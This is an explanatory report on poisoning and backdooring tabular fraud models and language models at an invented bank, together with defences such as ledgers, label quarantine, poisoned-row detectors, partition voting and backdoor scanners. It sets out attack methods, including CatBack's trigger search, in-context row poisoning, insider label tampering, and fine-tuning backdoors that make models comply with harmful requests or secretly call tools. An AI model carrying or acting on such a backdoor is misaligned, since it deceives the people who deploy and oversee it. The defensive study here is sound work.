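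*Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (Alparslan, 2026) provides some experimental support for this argument. For comparison with the foundation models, Alparslan trained three conventional models on tables of at most 2,400 rows, each containing one mislabeled copy of a chosen row. That single copy flipped 98.7% of a random forest's previously correct predictions for the chosen rows and 52% for CatBoost, a boosted-tree model. It flipped only 1.8% for logistic regression, which fits one weight per feature to the whole table and can't make an exception for a small region. A bank's trees, trained on millions of rows, would normally need far more than one row to form a group, so the result supports the mechanism but is weak evidence of how many labels an attacker would need.

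False disputes push the model the other way. Suppose a rival of an online shop recruits 150 cardholders to buy something there and then deny the purchase. If the shop has 2,000 payments a year, its apparent fraud share rises to 7.5%, above the 5% threshold, and the bank may start to block the shop's honest customers.

The feedback loop makes false disputes harder to undo than missing ones. If false disputes lead the bank to block a shop, few of the shop's payments go through, so few new "legitimate" labels arrive to correct the mistake. Missing disputes let real fraud through, but the gang then moves on to larger payments, victims complain, and correct labels arrive after the usual delay.

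### What a test set reveals

Wrong labels and backdoors affect the usual accuracy figures differently. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (Khan and Abusaqer, 2026) compared them on two standard sets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). Khan and Abusaqer trained logistic regression, a linear support vector machine and a random forest on 8,000 images from each set, after poisoning 5%, 10% or 20% of the images. For label flipping, they gave randomly chosen images a wrong label. For the backdoor, they put a white three-by-three-pixel square in the corner of each poisoned image and changed the image's label to class 0.

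Flipping 20% of the labels reduced the accuracy of logistic regression on MNIST from 90.1% to 83.0%. The random forest lost less than one percentage point in every test. The backdoor succeeded on 96.7% to 100% of triggered images across all models and poisoning rates. Accuracy on clean images fell by at most 1.2 points on MNIST. The largest drop on Fashion-MNIST was 3.3 points, for the support vector machine at a 20% poisoning rate.

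Random flipping of this kind is an availability attack, and few attackers could flip that many of a bank's labels, since 5% of the invented bank's rows is 6 million. The concentrated label attack described above would be much less visible. Even if the model had caught every fraud in the gift-card region before the attack and missed them all afterwards, overall recall would drop only from 80% to about 79%. Khan and Abusaqer kept their test labels clean, but a bank's test labels usually come from the same disputes as its training labels, so the mislabelled frauds would count as honest payments that the model was right to approve.

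### Backdoors in tables

An attacker can hide a white square in the corner of an image, but a table row has a few dozen columns with different meanings, and some hold categories that can't be shifted by a small amount. *CatBack* (Tajalli, Koffas and Picek, 2025) gets around this by replacing each category with a number based on how common it is, from 0 for the most frequent to nearly 1 for the rarest. The attacker can then adjust a merchant type or a country numerically, as they would a transaction amount.

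Next, the attacker trains a model on the data and searches for one set of changes, δ, that pushes many different rows towards the target class. If x̂ is a row after the changes, clipped to the valid range of each column, the search minimises the average of

−log f(x̂) + β‖x̂ − m‖₁ + λ‖x̂ − m‖₂²

where f(x̂) is the model's probability for the target class and m holds the most common value in each column. The first term makes the trigger effective, and the other two keep the altered rows close to ordinary values. The attacker applies δ to a random 1% to 10% of the training rows, gives them the target label and converts the numbers back to categories. The victim then trains on the table as usual. Later, the attacker makes the same changes to any input that should get the target label.

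Tajalli and colleagues tested this on five public datasets and four models, three of them neural networks and the fourth XGBoost, which uses boosted trees. XGBoost has no gradient to guide the search, so they designed the trigger on one of the neural networks, then trained XGBoost on the poisoned table. They also uploaded poisoned tables to Google's AutoML service, which chose and trained a model without any warning. They compared CatBack with Tabdoor, an earlier attack by Pleiter and colleagues. The results below are for target class 1, with CatBack poisoning 2% of the rows.

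| Dataset | Tabdoor success, XGBoost | CatBack success, XGBoost | CatBack success, AutoML | AutoML accuracy, clean → poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card fraud | 99.97% | 99.97% | 100% | 99.95% → 99.97% |
| Census income | 18.61% | 99.51% | 98.11% | 87.31% → 87.21% |
| Bank marketing | 99.31% | 97.27% | 96.99% | 86.18% → 87.86% |
| Forest cover | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96.19% → 97.33% |
| Higgs boson | 100% | 100% | 100% | 76.97% → 76.63% |

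Tabdoor changes only numerical columns, which may be why it did badly on the census data, where more than half the columns are categorical. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri, Challa and colleagues, 2026) reports that Pleiter and colleagues also built a clean-label variant, which inserts a trigger without changing the labels.

In the credit-card dataset, class 1 is fraud, so the table shows a trigger that makes payments look fraudulent, while a gang would usually want the opposite. CatBack also reached a 99.87% success rate on XGBoost with "legitimate" as the target and 1% of rows poisoned. But Tajalli and colleagues count every triggered input that the model puts in the target class as a success, and they state no exception for inputs already in that class. Since 99.8% of the payments in this dataset are legitimate, most of that 99.87% could come from payments that the model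 would have approved anyway. The census and marketing data are better evidence because their classes are more even, and the attack succeeded more than 93% of the time on XGBoost with either class as the target and 1% of rows poisoned.

The poisoning rates are also high for an outsider. *CatBack* has no results for rates below 1%, which at the invented bank is 1.2 million rows a year, ten times the number of frauds. A card gang could not poison that many rows, but an insider who can edit the training table could. So could a data vendor whose values reach every row, if it also had help with the labels.

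An attacker can design the trigger using a small part of the data. When Tajalli and colleagues let the attacker see only 10% of it, the attack's success rate stayed above 99% for all four models on the credit-card dataset but fell to between 52% and 83% on the much smaller marketing dataset. The attack also evaded most of the detection methods they tried.

### Context examples

In the main experiment, Alparslan attacked two tabular foundation models, TabICL and TabPFN, by replacing one to five random rows of the example table with exact copies of a chosen row, each with the wrong label. The tables came from 30 public datasets and held 432 to 2,400 rows. A single copy flipped 53% of TabICL's previously correct predictions for the chosen rows and 65% of TabPFN's. Three copies flipped almost all of them. The models' ability to rank the remaining rows barely changed, so an overall performance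 check would have missed the attack.

As a control, Alparslan put the same copies in the same places with the correct label. These copies flipped one prediction across all models in the study, including the conventional ones, so the wrong label caused the effect. They also corrected about 80% of the predictions that the two foundation models had got wrong.

One poisoned row can flip a TabPFN prediction because of how the model's last step works. The model gives each example a weight, the weights add up to one, and it predicts the label with more than half of the total. In the cases that flipped after one poisoned row, that row received 31% of the weight on average. The share held by genuine rows of the wrong class rose from 11% to 45%, because the poisoned copy made them appear more relevant. Neither share is a majority alone, but together they exceed half. If the table already contained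 a genuine duplicate of the chosen row with the right label, a single poisoned copy never flipped the prediction. Crowded regions of the data therefore resist this attack much better than sparse ones, as they do in the card model.

Nassiri and colleagues planted a backdoor in the table of labelled examples given to TabPFN and TabICL, using two datasets of network traffic. They put a trigger on 10 of 2,000 examples and labelled those 10 as harmless. The trigger set a few features to ten standard deviations above their mean. Malicious traffic with the same trigger then passed as harmless in 95.9% of cases for TabPFN and 99.7% for TabICL on one dataset, and in 100% and 99.7% on the other. Flipping labels without a trigger had a much weaker effect. TabICL's accuracy fell to about 88% only when they relabelled 20% of the rows. Filling up to 20% of the table with genuine, correctly labelled rows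 that lay close to the opposite class had no consistent effect, though they tested only one way of choosing such rows.

Their control was an XGBoost model trained on clean data, and the trigger never changed its predictions. This confirms that the attack worked through the example table, but it doesn't show that boosted trees are safer, because this model wasn't trained on any poisoned rows. Alparslan's comparison is more informative on that point, since CatBoost was trained on the poisoned rows and its predictions flipped about as often as TabICL's. The vulnerability is old, but a live example table lets an insider add a row, wait for the decision and then delete the row.

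Both studies tested conditions that differ from real fraud detection. Nassiri and colleagues used balanced classes and an extreme trigger that real data would rarely contain. Alparslan's collection includes a card-payment dataset, but it supplied only five fraudulent rows to attack. The attacker in Alparslan's study also had to know every feature value of the chosen row in advance. This condition is easier to meet than it sounds for the invented bank's merchant model, because applicants fill in most of the features themselves. A gang could register three similar shell companies, let them trade honestly until the bank adds them to the table, correctly labelled as good merchants, and then apply with a fourth.

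Language models that look up documents can also be poisoned through those documents. *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026) describes tests on a model that retrieves policy rules before it answers. The model retrieved one malicious rule, which made up 1.6% of the knowledge base, for about 85% of the prompts. A model may not obey every rule it retrieves, but a bank whose loan-checking model looks up its lending policy should restrict who can edit that policy as strictly as who can edit training data.

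### Fine-tuning text

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make language models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, adding 100, 250 or 500 documents in which the trigger preceded gibberish. A hundred documents were not enough at any size. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text. Most earlier research on poisoned language models had assumed that an attacker needs a fixed share of the training data, which would make larger datasets harder to poison.

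Few banks train a language model from scratch, so the fine-tuning experiments are more relevant to them. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 question-and-answer pairs, some of which taught it to answer in German after a trigger. At all three sizes, 50 to 90 poisoned pairs were enough for a success rate above 80%. They found the same pattern with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which they taught to comply with harmful requests that were followed by a trigger. Without the trigger, the model still refused almost all such requests.

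They fitted an equation to the GPT-3.5 results, in which n is the size of the dataset and b the number of poisoned examples:

success rate ≈ (2/n)^(0.9^b)

Each extra poisoned example shrinks the exponent by a tenth. As the exponent approaches zero, the success rate approaches 100% for any n. The equation gives 32 examples for 80% success at n = 1,000 and 37 at n = 100,000. Both figures are below the 50 to 90 in the experiments, so the equation is useful for showing the general trend but shouldn't be used to set a safety limit. Souly and colleagues warn that small changes in the data can produce a different formula.

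The number of poisoned pairs needed also depends on how the bank trains the model. With 1,000 pairs in total, a higher learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) reduced it from 90 to 20. Poisoned examples worked best when they were mixed evenly through the data. When they all came at the start, later training on clean examples mostly erased the backdoor.

Later studies mostly agree that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data, but they disagree widely about how many are needed. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) covers adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that many firms train instead of changing the whole model. With 23 poisoned examples, the backdoor succeeded more than 90% of the time on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and 15 or fewer were enough to do the same on a 7-billion-parameter model.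 In *SilentCall* (2026), the backdoor made a 4-billion-parameter model secretly call an outside tool. None of its 161 training runs succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up 49% of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000.

The behaviour the attacker wants probably explains part of this gap. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that when poison made up 0.01% or less of the original training text, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts after the model's later training, though each setting was run only once. Simple misclassification, which is what an attacker of a compliance model would want, seems easier to plant. In *ToxScreen* (2026), it was the most broadly successful goal and worked almost every time on models with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters. On Llama-3.1-8B, however, it worked only 2% to 15% of the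 time, so a bank can't infer its own risk from published results for a different model.

Adding clean data can help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that a small poisoned set that failed to plant a backdoor on its own could do so reliably when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. Their explanation is that the poisoned examples alone leave it unclear which feature calls for the unusual answer. The clean examples look the same but lack the trigger, so the model learns to give the unusual answer only when the trigger is present. A bank's fine-tuning set is similarly uniform, with thousands of assessments written to one template.

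Suppose the hypothetical bank fine-tuned its loan-checking model on 8,000 assessments by its own analysts. An analyst who wrote two poisoned assessments a day would produce 90 in nine weeks, or 1.1% of the set. In each one, the analyst could approve a weak application that mentions a certain consulting firm. An outside company would find this harder, because it controls the text of its applications but needs an honest analyst to approve them.

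### Downloaded weights and the code that comes with them

A downloaded model may contain a backdoor because its publisher added one, someone took over the publisher's account, or an outsider poisoned the public data that an honest publisher used to train it. Poisoning public data can be cheap. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats to generative AI, cites an estimate that poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, a large public collection of images and captions, would cost about $60.

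*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that most research on attacks and defences assumes that at most about 5% of the data is poisoned, because someone who slips rows into another party's data has to avoid notice. A dishonest publisher of a base model can poison any share of its training data, including all of it. A defence that works against a bribed analyst may therefore fail against a malicious base model.

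Fine-tuning on the bank's own clean data may weaken an inherited backdoor, but the bank can't count on it. Souly and colleagues used about 100 corrective examples to cut the success rate of their German backdoor in GPT-3.5 from almost 100% to below 30%. Those examples showed the model answering German questions in English, so they targeted a behaviour the researchers already knew about, whereas a bank doesn't know what to correct. Earlier work cited by Souly and colleagues also found that backdoors survived safety training more often in larger models.

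A downloaded model can also contain malicious code. Some model files use Python's pickle format, which can run arbitrary commands when a program opens the file. Some models also come with their own scripts, which the loading software runs if the user allows it. Malicious code in either form runs before the model makes any predictions, with the same permissions as the loading program. On a training server, it could copy customer records, steal passwords or change the label store. It could also alter the training script to add a trigger to some rows as they load, so the stored data would still look clean on inspection.

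Unlike malicious code hidden in a model file, a learned backdoor can only make the model give a wrong output when the trigger appears. It consists of ordinary numbers among the model's billions of weights, so a virus scanner can't detect it. The publisher's digital signature proves only that the file is the one the publisher released. Saving the weights in a format that holds only numbers, such as safetensors, keeps code out of the weights file but doesn't remove a backdoor. Replacing the model removes the backdoor, but it doesn't recover passwords that malicious code has already stolen.

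## Detecting and limiting poisoning

No single check covers every route by which an attacker can poison a model, so a bank needs several, at different times.

| When | Check | Finds | Main cost | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Ledger, hashes, signatures, fewer people with write access | Records that someone changed after the bank stored them | Engineering time | False records that arrive through normal channels |
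| Before training | Quarantine of new labels, comparison by analyst, merchant and source | Reversed disputes, people or shops with odd label patterns | Slower learning about new fraud | Small or patient attacks |
| During training | Poisoned-row detectors | Scattered wrong labels, some backdoors | Extra training runs, analysts' time | Concentrated false labels, ordinary-looking rows |
| During training | Partition-and-vote training | Nothing, but it limits what a few rows can do | Weaker models | Attacks with many rows |
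| Before release | Training with and without each source | A source that changes one kind of decision | One training run per source | Triggers absent from the test cases |
| Before release | Backdoor scan of a language model | Fixed trigger phrases, mostly with fixed outputs | Computing time, access to the weights | Triggers based on a topic or situation |
| After release | Search for patterns in missed frauds | A backdoor in use | Losses during the label delay | Attacks that nobody reports |

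### Provenance and write access

NSA and its partner agencies recommend hashes, digital signatures and an append-only ledger for training data. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file, and changing even one character of the file gives a different code. A digital signature ties that code to the holder of a secret key. The ledger lists changes to the data, and people can add entries but not edit them. Whoever revises the data signs the revision, which becomes a new entry. The training job checks the database's certificate before each run. If the check fails, the bank should stop the training and audit the whole database.

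At the invented bank, such a ledger would replace the label store, which keeps only the latest value. If a label changed from "fraud" to "legitimate", the ledger would keep both values, the time of the change, and the name of the employee or automated job that made it. The bank should also shorten the list of 14 employees and three automated jobs that can change a closed label, and have a second person approve any changes they still make. Of everything in the table, these measures probably give the most protection for the effort.

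A signature proves where a label came from, but not that the label is true. A bribed analyst can sign a false label with a valid key. If a cardholder lies to dispute a purchase, the card network passes on the dispute and the bank signs it. The agencies make a similar point about content credentials, which are signed records of a media file's origin and edits. These records don't establish whether the content is "true". Signatures become more useful once the bank has caught one false label, because it can then find every other label from the same person and every model trained on those labels.

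The agencies also advise asking suppliers of data and base models to certify that their products contain no known compromised data. A supplier could honestly certify this for a model that has an undiscovered backdoor.

Their suggestion to outnumber poisoned examples with clean ones needs more caution. They limit it to cases with few poisoned examples, but Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples needed to plant a backdoor barely grew with the size of the dataset. Clarke and colleagues also found that clean examples could help plant one. In a boosted-tree model, more clean data helps only if it describes the same kind of payment as the poisoned rows.

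### Quarantine and comparison of labels

To protect public datasets, the agencies suggest that sites such as Wikipedia freeze edits long enough for someone to review them before releasing a snapshot. A bank can do the same with labels by keeping new ones out of training for a few weeks. In that time, some false disputes will fail and some late disputes will arrive. But the quarantine adds to the label delay. In the Coinbase data, a four-week quarantine would have further delayed training on all 206 frauds in the sudden burst. One compromise is to use new fraud labels to write temporary rules by hand, which expire unless the labels survive review.

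The case for quarantine is stronger for the merchant model, where even a one-day hold with a second approver would stop an insider from adding an example row, waiting for a decision and deleting it. The bank can also check whether a row nearly identical to a new application entered the table recently. It shouldn't simply delete duplicates, though, because genuine copies with the right label protected some rows in Alparslan's tests.

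Comparing analysts' clearance rates works best over long periods. Suppose 50 analysts at the invented bank each close 400 randomly assigned cases a month and clear 80% of them as legitimate. An honest analyst would clear about 320, with a standard deviation of 8. An analyst who wrongly clears 10 frauds a month would clear about 330, too small a difference to stand out. Over a year, the same analyst would clear 120 more than the expected 3,840, a gap of more than four standard deviations. The blind review of 200 closed cases a month is much less likely to find this analyst, because it covers 1% of cases and so has about a 10% chance each month of including any of the 10 frauds. The comparison depends on random assignment, because an honest analyst who specialises in one kind of fraud may have a different clearance rate from colleagues.

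When cardholders dispute payments to a merchant, the bank can check who they are. If 150 cardholders deny buying from one shop, shared devices or recently opened accounts would suggest an organised campaign. The bank can also compare labels when a payment has two from different sources, such as an analyst's decision and a later chargeback. This doesn't work for fraud that nobody disputes, because there is no second label. In the gift-card example, the only trace would be the drop in the apparent fraud share from 20.8% to 1.0%, which the bank would see only if it had kept an earlier figure for that kind of payment.

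### How poisoned-row detectors work

Label-noise detection uses models to find training rows that may be mislabelled. The bank splits the rows into, say, five parts, trains a model on four and scores the fifth, then repeats this until every row has a score from a model that wasn't trained on it. An analyst then reviews the rows whose labels strongly contradict their scores. The method works with boosted trees, takes five training runs and is good at finding scattered mistakes.

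It fails badly on the gift-card attack, in which 1,000 of 1,050 frauds are labelled "legitimate". The false labels fall in all five parts, so each model learns that only about 1% of these payments are fraudulent and predicts "legitimate" for the mislabelled ones. The 50 correctly labelled frauds look suspicious instead, so a bank that automatically "corrected" suspicious labels would mark those as legitimate too.

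Nearest-neighbour disagreement doesn't need a trained model. A program puts the columns on a common scale, finds the 10 rows most similar to each row, and counts how many have a different label. This takes a lot of computation with 120 million rows, and someone has to decide how far apart two countries or merchant types are. The low base rate is a bigger problem, because with one fraud per 1,000 payments, many correctly labelled frauds have 10 legitimate neighbours and look like errors. The method also misses concentrated false labels, because those rows are each other's neighbours and their labels match.

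Spectral signatures require a neural network's internal activations, the numbers that its hidden layers produce for each input. For every training row in a class, the program takes the activations h from a late layer, subtracts the class average h̄, and finds the direction v along which the results vary most. Each row's score is

((h − h̄) · v)²

If the network has learned to treat triggered rows alike, those rows may lie far out along v. The bank removes the highest-scoring rows and retrains the network.

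Activation clustering takes the same activations, compresses them to a few dimensions and splits each class into two groups. A small, compact group may contain the triggered rows. But it may also be a natural subgroup of fraud, such as stolen cards or account takeovers, so an analyst still has to check what its rows have in common.

Influence estimation traces a suspicious prediction back to the training rows behind it. The exact method is to retrain the model without a row and measure how much the prediction changes. NIST's attack taxonomy (Vassilev et al., 2025) describes a related method called RONI, which excludes a row if adding it lowers the model's accuracy. Retraining once for each of 120 million rows is infeasible, so practical methods approximate each row's effect. For neural networks they typically use gradients, and for boosted trees they can count how often a training row lands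 in the same final groups as the suspicious payment.

*Concept Influence* (2026) reports that its best method for this kind of tracing scored 0.946 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall. The test used a language model that produced malicious text after a trigger. But the model had only 33 million parameters, and its triggered output was conspicuous, such as a repeated hostile phrase or text in capitals. A wrongly approved loan would be harder to trace because it looks like any other approval.

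| Method | Works on boosted trees? | Needs internal activations? |
|---|---|---|
| Label-noise detection | Yes | No |
| Nearest-neighbour disagreement | Yes | No |
| Spectral signatures | Only through a separate neural network | Yes |
| Activation clustering | Only through a separate neural network | Yes |
| Influence estimates | Yes, with tree-specific approximations | No, but neural versions need gradients |

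A bank that uses boosted trees could train a neural network on the same training data just to inspect its activations, but a backdoor would not necessarily leave the same traces in both models.

According to NIST, cleaning the training data works better when the attacker controls a fairly large share of it, and less well against stealthy attacks. NIST also cites an impossibility result for attacks on one subpopulation, such as the gift-card attack, so we can't expect a better detector to solve that problem.

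### Why an unusual row isn't necessarily a harmful one

Tajalli and colleagues tested whether outlier detectors could find the rows poisoned by CatBack, their backdoor attack on tabular data. Isolation Forest splits the data at random and flags rows that end up alone after few splits. On the census data, it flagged 520 clean rows and none of the 520 poisoned ones. On the forest-cover data, it flagged 9,296 clean rows and none of the 9,296 poisoned ones. Picking the same number of rows at random would have caught about 10 poisoned rows in the census data and 186 in the forest-cover data.

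DBSCAN, which groups rows into dense clusters and treats the rest as outliers, did little better. It flagged 56% of the clean census rows but only 18% of the poisoned ones. On the forest cover data, it flagged 23% of the poisoned rows, along with 63,079 clean ones.

The detectors could do worse than chance, probably because CatBack keeps altered rows close to common values, which may make them look more ordinary than genuine rows. Spectral signatures also failed in more than three quarters of cases, even though Tajalli and colleagues gave the detector the true poisoning rate and let it flag 1.5 times that share of rows. It mostly worked on the bank-marketing data, their smallest dataset.

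An outlier detector of this kind uses a row's inputs but not its label. The harm a row does depends on how its inputs relate to its label and on how many similar rows are in the training data. The detector may therefore flag a correctly labeled $40,000 payment for a piano, which teaches the model nothing false, and miss a mislabeled $20 gift-card purchase, which may help fraud to pass. Many real frauds are also unusual, so a bank that deletes outliers may delete the most useful training examples. NSA and its partners recommend using anomaly detection to identify and remove suspicious data before training. For fraud data, it's safer to send such rows to an analyst than to remove them automatically.

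### Partition-and-vote training

Some defences limit the effect of poisoned rows without finding them. NIST lists one called Deep Partition Aggregation, which splits the training data into separate parts and trains a model on each. The models then vote on every payment. If the bank assigns rows to parts by a fixed payment number, changing one row can affect only one model's vote.

Suppose 15 models vote on a payment, with 11 for "fraud" and four for "legitimate". Each vote that an attacker switches reduces the lead by two, so the count goes from 11–4 to 10–5, 9–6 and 8–7. A fourth switch makes it 7–8 and reverses the decision. The attacker therefore can't change this decision by altering three rows, whatever those rows contain. With a votes for the winner and b for the other side, and a tie counting as a loss, the certified number of rows is

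r = ⌊(a − b − 1) / 2⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. Here r = ⌊(11 − 4 − 1) / 2⌋ = 3.

A bound of three rows gives very little protection to a bank with 120 million rows. With 1,001 parts and a unanimous vote, the bound rises to 500 rows, but each model would train on only about 120 frauds. Certifying a decision against the 1,000 false labels in the gift-card attack would take at least 2,001 parts, with about 60 frauds in each. Models trained on so few frauds would probably miss far more fraud than the attacker could add.

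The bound is more useful if the bank divides the data by people instead of rows. If all of an analyst's labels go into the same part, the 11–4 vote holds against three bribed analysts, however many labels each one changes. The bank can also divide the data by merchant or data vendor. But the parts must be separate. A feature such as "this merchant's past fraud rate", calculated from the whole dataset, would let one false label affect all 15 models and void the guarantee. Even a valid certificate means only that the poison didn't change the answer, which may have been wrong anyway.

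The NSA and its partners also recommend combining several models, because poisoning may affect only some of them. That holds only if the models learn from different data, since models trained on the same poisoned table may all learn the same backdoor.

### The trusted holdout and a release test

A bank's ordinary test set often contains the same false labels as its training set. The bank therefore needs a trusted holdout, a set of cases with verified labels that never enters training and that few people can change. Two analysts check each case independently, and if nobody disputed a payment, the bank asks the cardholder whether it was genuine. Payments that the model would block can come from a control group, a small random share of flagged cases that the bank lets through to learn their true labels.

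At the invented bank, the holdout has 3,000 frauds and 12,000 legitimate payments. At 20 minutes of staff time per case, building it takes 5,000 hours, or about a year's work for three employees. The bank has to replace some cases regularly as fraud changes. The holdout can still miss some fraud, because a fraudster who opened an account under a false identity will confirm any payment the bank asks about.

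Before each release, the bank trains one model on all its data and, for each data source, another model on everything except that source. It compares the models on the holdout, both overall and on narrow slices such as one type of merchant at one time of day.

Suppose a gang wants a bank's model to let gift-card fraud through. The bank's usual sources contain 2,000 honest payments and 200 correctly labelled frauds of this kind. The fraud share is 9.1%, which is above the bank's 5% threshold, so the model flags such payments. The gang then uses its own cards to make 2,800 harmless $20 purchases through a payment partner that sends the bank data. The fraud share falls to 4.0%, and the model starts to let these payments through. The attack costs the gang $1,680 in fees. Checking the labels does not detect this clean-label poisoning, because the labels are all correct.

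| Invented holdout | Frauds | Caught by model with all sources | Caught by model without the partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift-card slice | 60 | 6 (10.0%) | 45 (75.0%) |
| Everything else | 2,940 | 2,364 (80.4%) | 2,358 (80.2%) |
| Total | 3,000 | 2,370 (79.0%) | 2,403 (80.1%) |

The difference in the totals is 1.1 percentage points, which could be dismissed as noise, but in the gift-card slice it is 65 points. The bank then pulls the partner's 2,800 rows in that slice and sorts them by shop, card and date. If nearly all of them come from one shop and 40 cards, the bank has found the attack. If they come from thousands of ordinary customers, the partner's customers may just be more honest, and the bank should add a column to the model's input that records where each payment came from.

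With eight sources and 500 slices, the bank makes 4,000 comparisons, and some will show large differences by chance. To measure this noise, it can retrain the full model several times, changing only the random seed, and see how much the results for each slice vary. The test needs nine training runs for eight sources, plus these repeats, which is practical for boosted trees but slow for a large neural network.

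The test would not detect the earlier gift-card attack, in which 1,000 frauds went undisputed. Leaving out the false rows doesn't supply the correct labels, so the slice would still have only 50 labelled frauds among 4,050 payments, or 1.2%, and both models would miss the fraud. The sign of the attack would be low recall in the slice for both models, so the bank should set a minimum recall for each important slice as well as compare models.

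Testing on the holdout will also miss a backdoor if no holdout case contains the trigger. The bank can partly address this by running both models on last month's live payments and reading the cases where they disagree. This comparison needs no labels. For the loan-checking model, the bank can leave out one analyst's assessments at a time. If leaving out one analyst changes the answer mainly for applications that mention a certain consulting firm, someone should read that analyst's work.

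### Scanning models for backdoors

Tajalli and colleagues also tried methods that examine a trained neural network instead of its training data. Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct the trigger, missed every backdoored tabular model, scoring each below its alarm threshold. Fine-Pruning, which removes neurons and then briefly retrains the network, cut the backdoor's success rate on the card-fraud data to 0.15% in one type of transformer but left it at 91% in another. Neither test included XGBoost, so the results offer little guidance to a bank that uses boosted trees.

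The most developed recent tool for open-weight language models, whose files anyone can download, comes from Microsoft. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that needs no knowledge of the trigger or its effect. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise their poisoned training examples.

The scanner first gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different settings for how it picks words. Some of the resulting text repeats poisoned training examples, trigger included. The scanner then looks for strings that recur across the outputs and breaks them into candidate triggers. It puts each candidate x in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates

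L(x) = average of (0.2A + 0.6H + 0.2D)

A measures the model's attention to the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt. H measures how unpredictable the output is, with penalties for stopping immediately or repeating one token. D is higher when the model's normal answer remains likely. A real trigger should make all three low. The scanner then tests the 10 candidates with the lowest L and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

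Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, 45 of which they had poisoned themselves.

| Models tested | Backdoor | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270m | Fixed phrase | 5 of 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Fixed phrase | 4 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | Fixed phrase | 12 of 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fixed phrase | 10 of 12 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Fixed phrase | 3 of 3 |
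| Two models from Hugging Face | Fixed phrase | 2 of 2 |
| Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B | Insecure code | 5 of 6 |
| Clean models | None | 0 of 13 |

The scanner found 36 of the 41 backdoors that produced a fixed phrase. On the Llama models with these backdoors, it found 83%, compared with 77% and 42% for two earlier methods. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but 13 is too few to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them.

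Defenders often need to find only part of a trigger, because part of it can be enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original trigger could also activate backdoors. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger, in which case defenders would need to find all of it.

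In the fixed-phrase tests with known training data, half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned. A dishonest publisher could poison as large a share, but the bribed analyst in the loan example contributed only 1.1%. The tests don't show that a model would memorise and leak poisoned examples as readily when they make up so little of the data.

The loan-checking model is also an awkward case because its normal output is already a short, predictable verdict. A trigger that changes "refer" to "approve" might therefore barely affect H, which has the largest weight in the formula. A bank should plant a few such backdoors in test copies of its own model and see whether the scanner finds them.

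Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the scanner needs the model's files, so it can't check a model the bank reaches only through an API. The scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and Microsoft says it shouldn't be treated as a "silver bullet".

Triggers based on a topic are harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's basic premise on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor. Already knowing what the backdoor did, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers defined by meaning, such as the year being 2028. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

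Another approach looks for backdoors without running the model. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) recovered an exact token of the trigger from the weights alone for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. In eight models trained with a penalty meant to defeat the method, the trigger no longer ranked first overall, although traces remained in the weights. This is a promising preprint by one independent researcher, but a bank can't yet rely on the method for a model with billions of parameters.

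The bank should scan a base model when it arrives and again after fine-tuning. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work in which fine-tuning itself activated a backdoor, so scanning only the downloaded file could miss it.

### Checks after release

Once a model is in use, the best place to look for a backdoor is among the confirmed frauds it missed. In the invented insider attack, 300 extra frauds pass each month, so the bank misses 2,300 instead of 2,000. If those 300 share a combination of merchant type, amount and device found in only one of every 10,000 honest payments, the combination will stand out because it accounts for 13% of the missed frauds. The bank then uses influence estimates and the ledger to find the training rows behind the pattern, and can roll back to a model trained before those rows arrived. The check takes little effort, but the losses continue until the labels arrive.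 It may also miss a trigger like CatBack's, which gives each altered row different final values.

A bank can monitor a language model's internal activations while the model runs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes 2024 experiments in which MacDiarmid and colleagues fitted a simple linear classifier, or probe, to the activations of backdoored models. When given a triggered prompt and a normal one, the probe ranked the first as more suspicious over 99% of the time, although the examples used to fit it contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. A bank could fit such a probe to its own model, but it couldn't measure how well the probe worked without knowing a real trigger.

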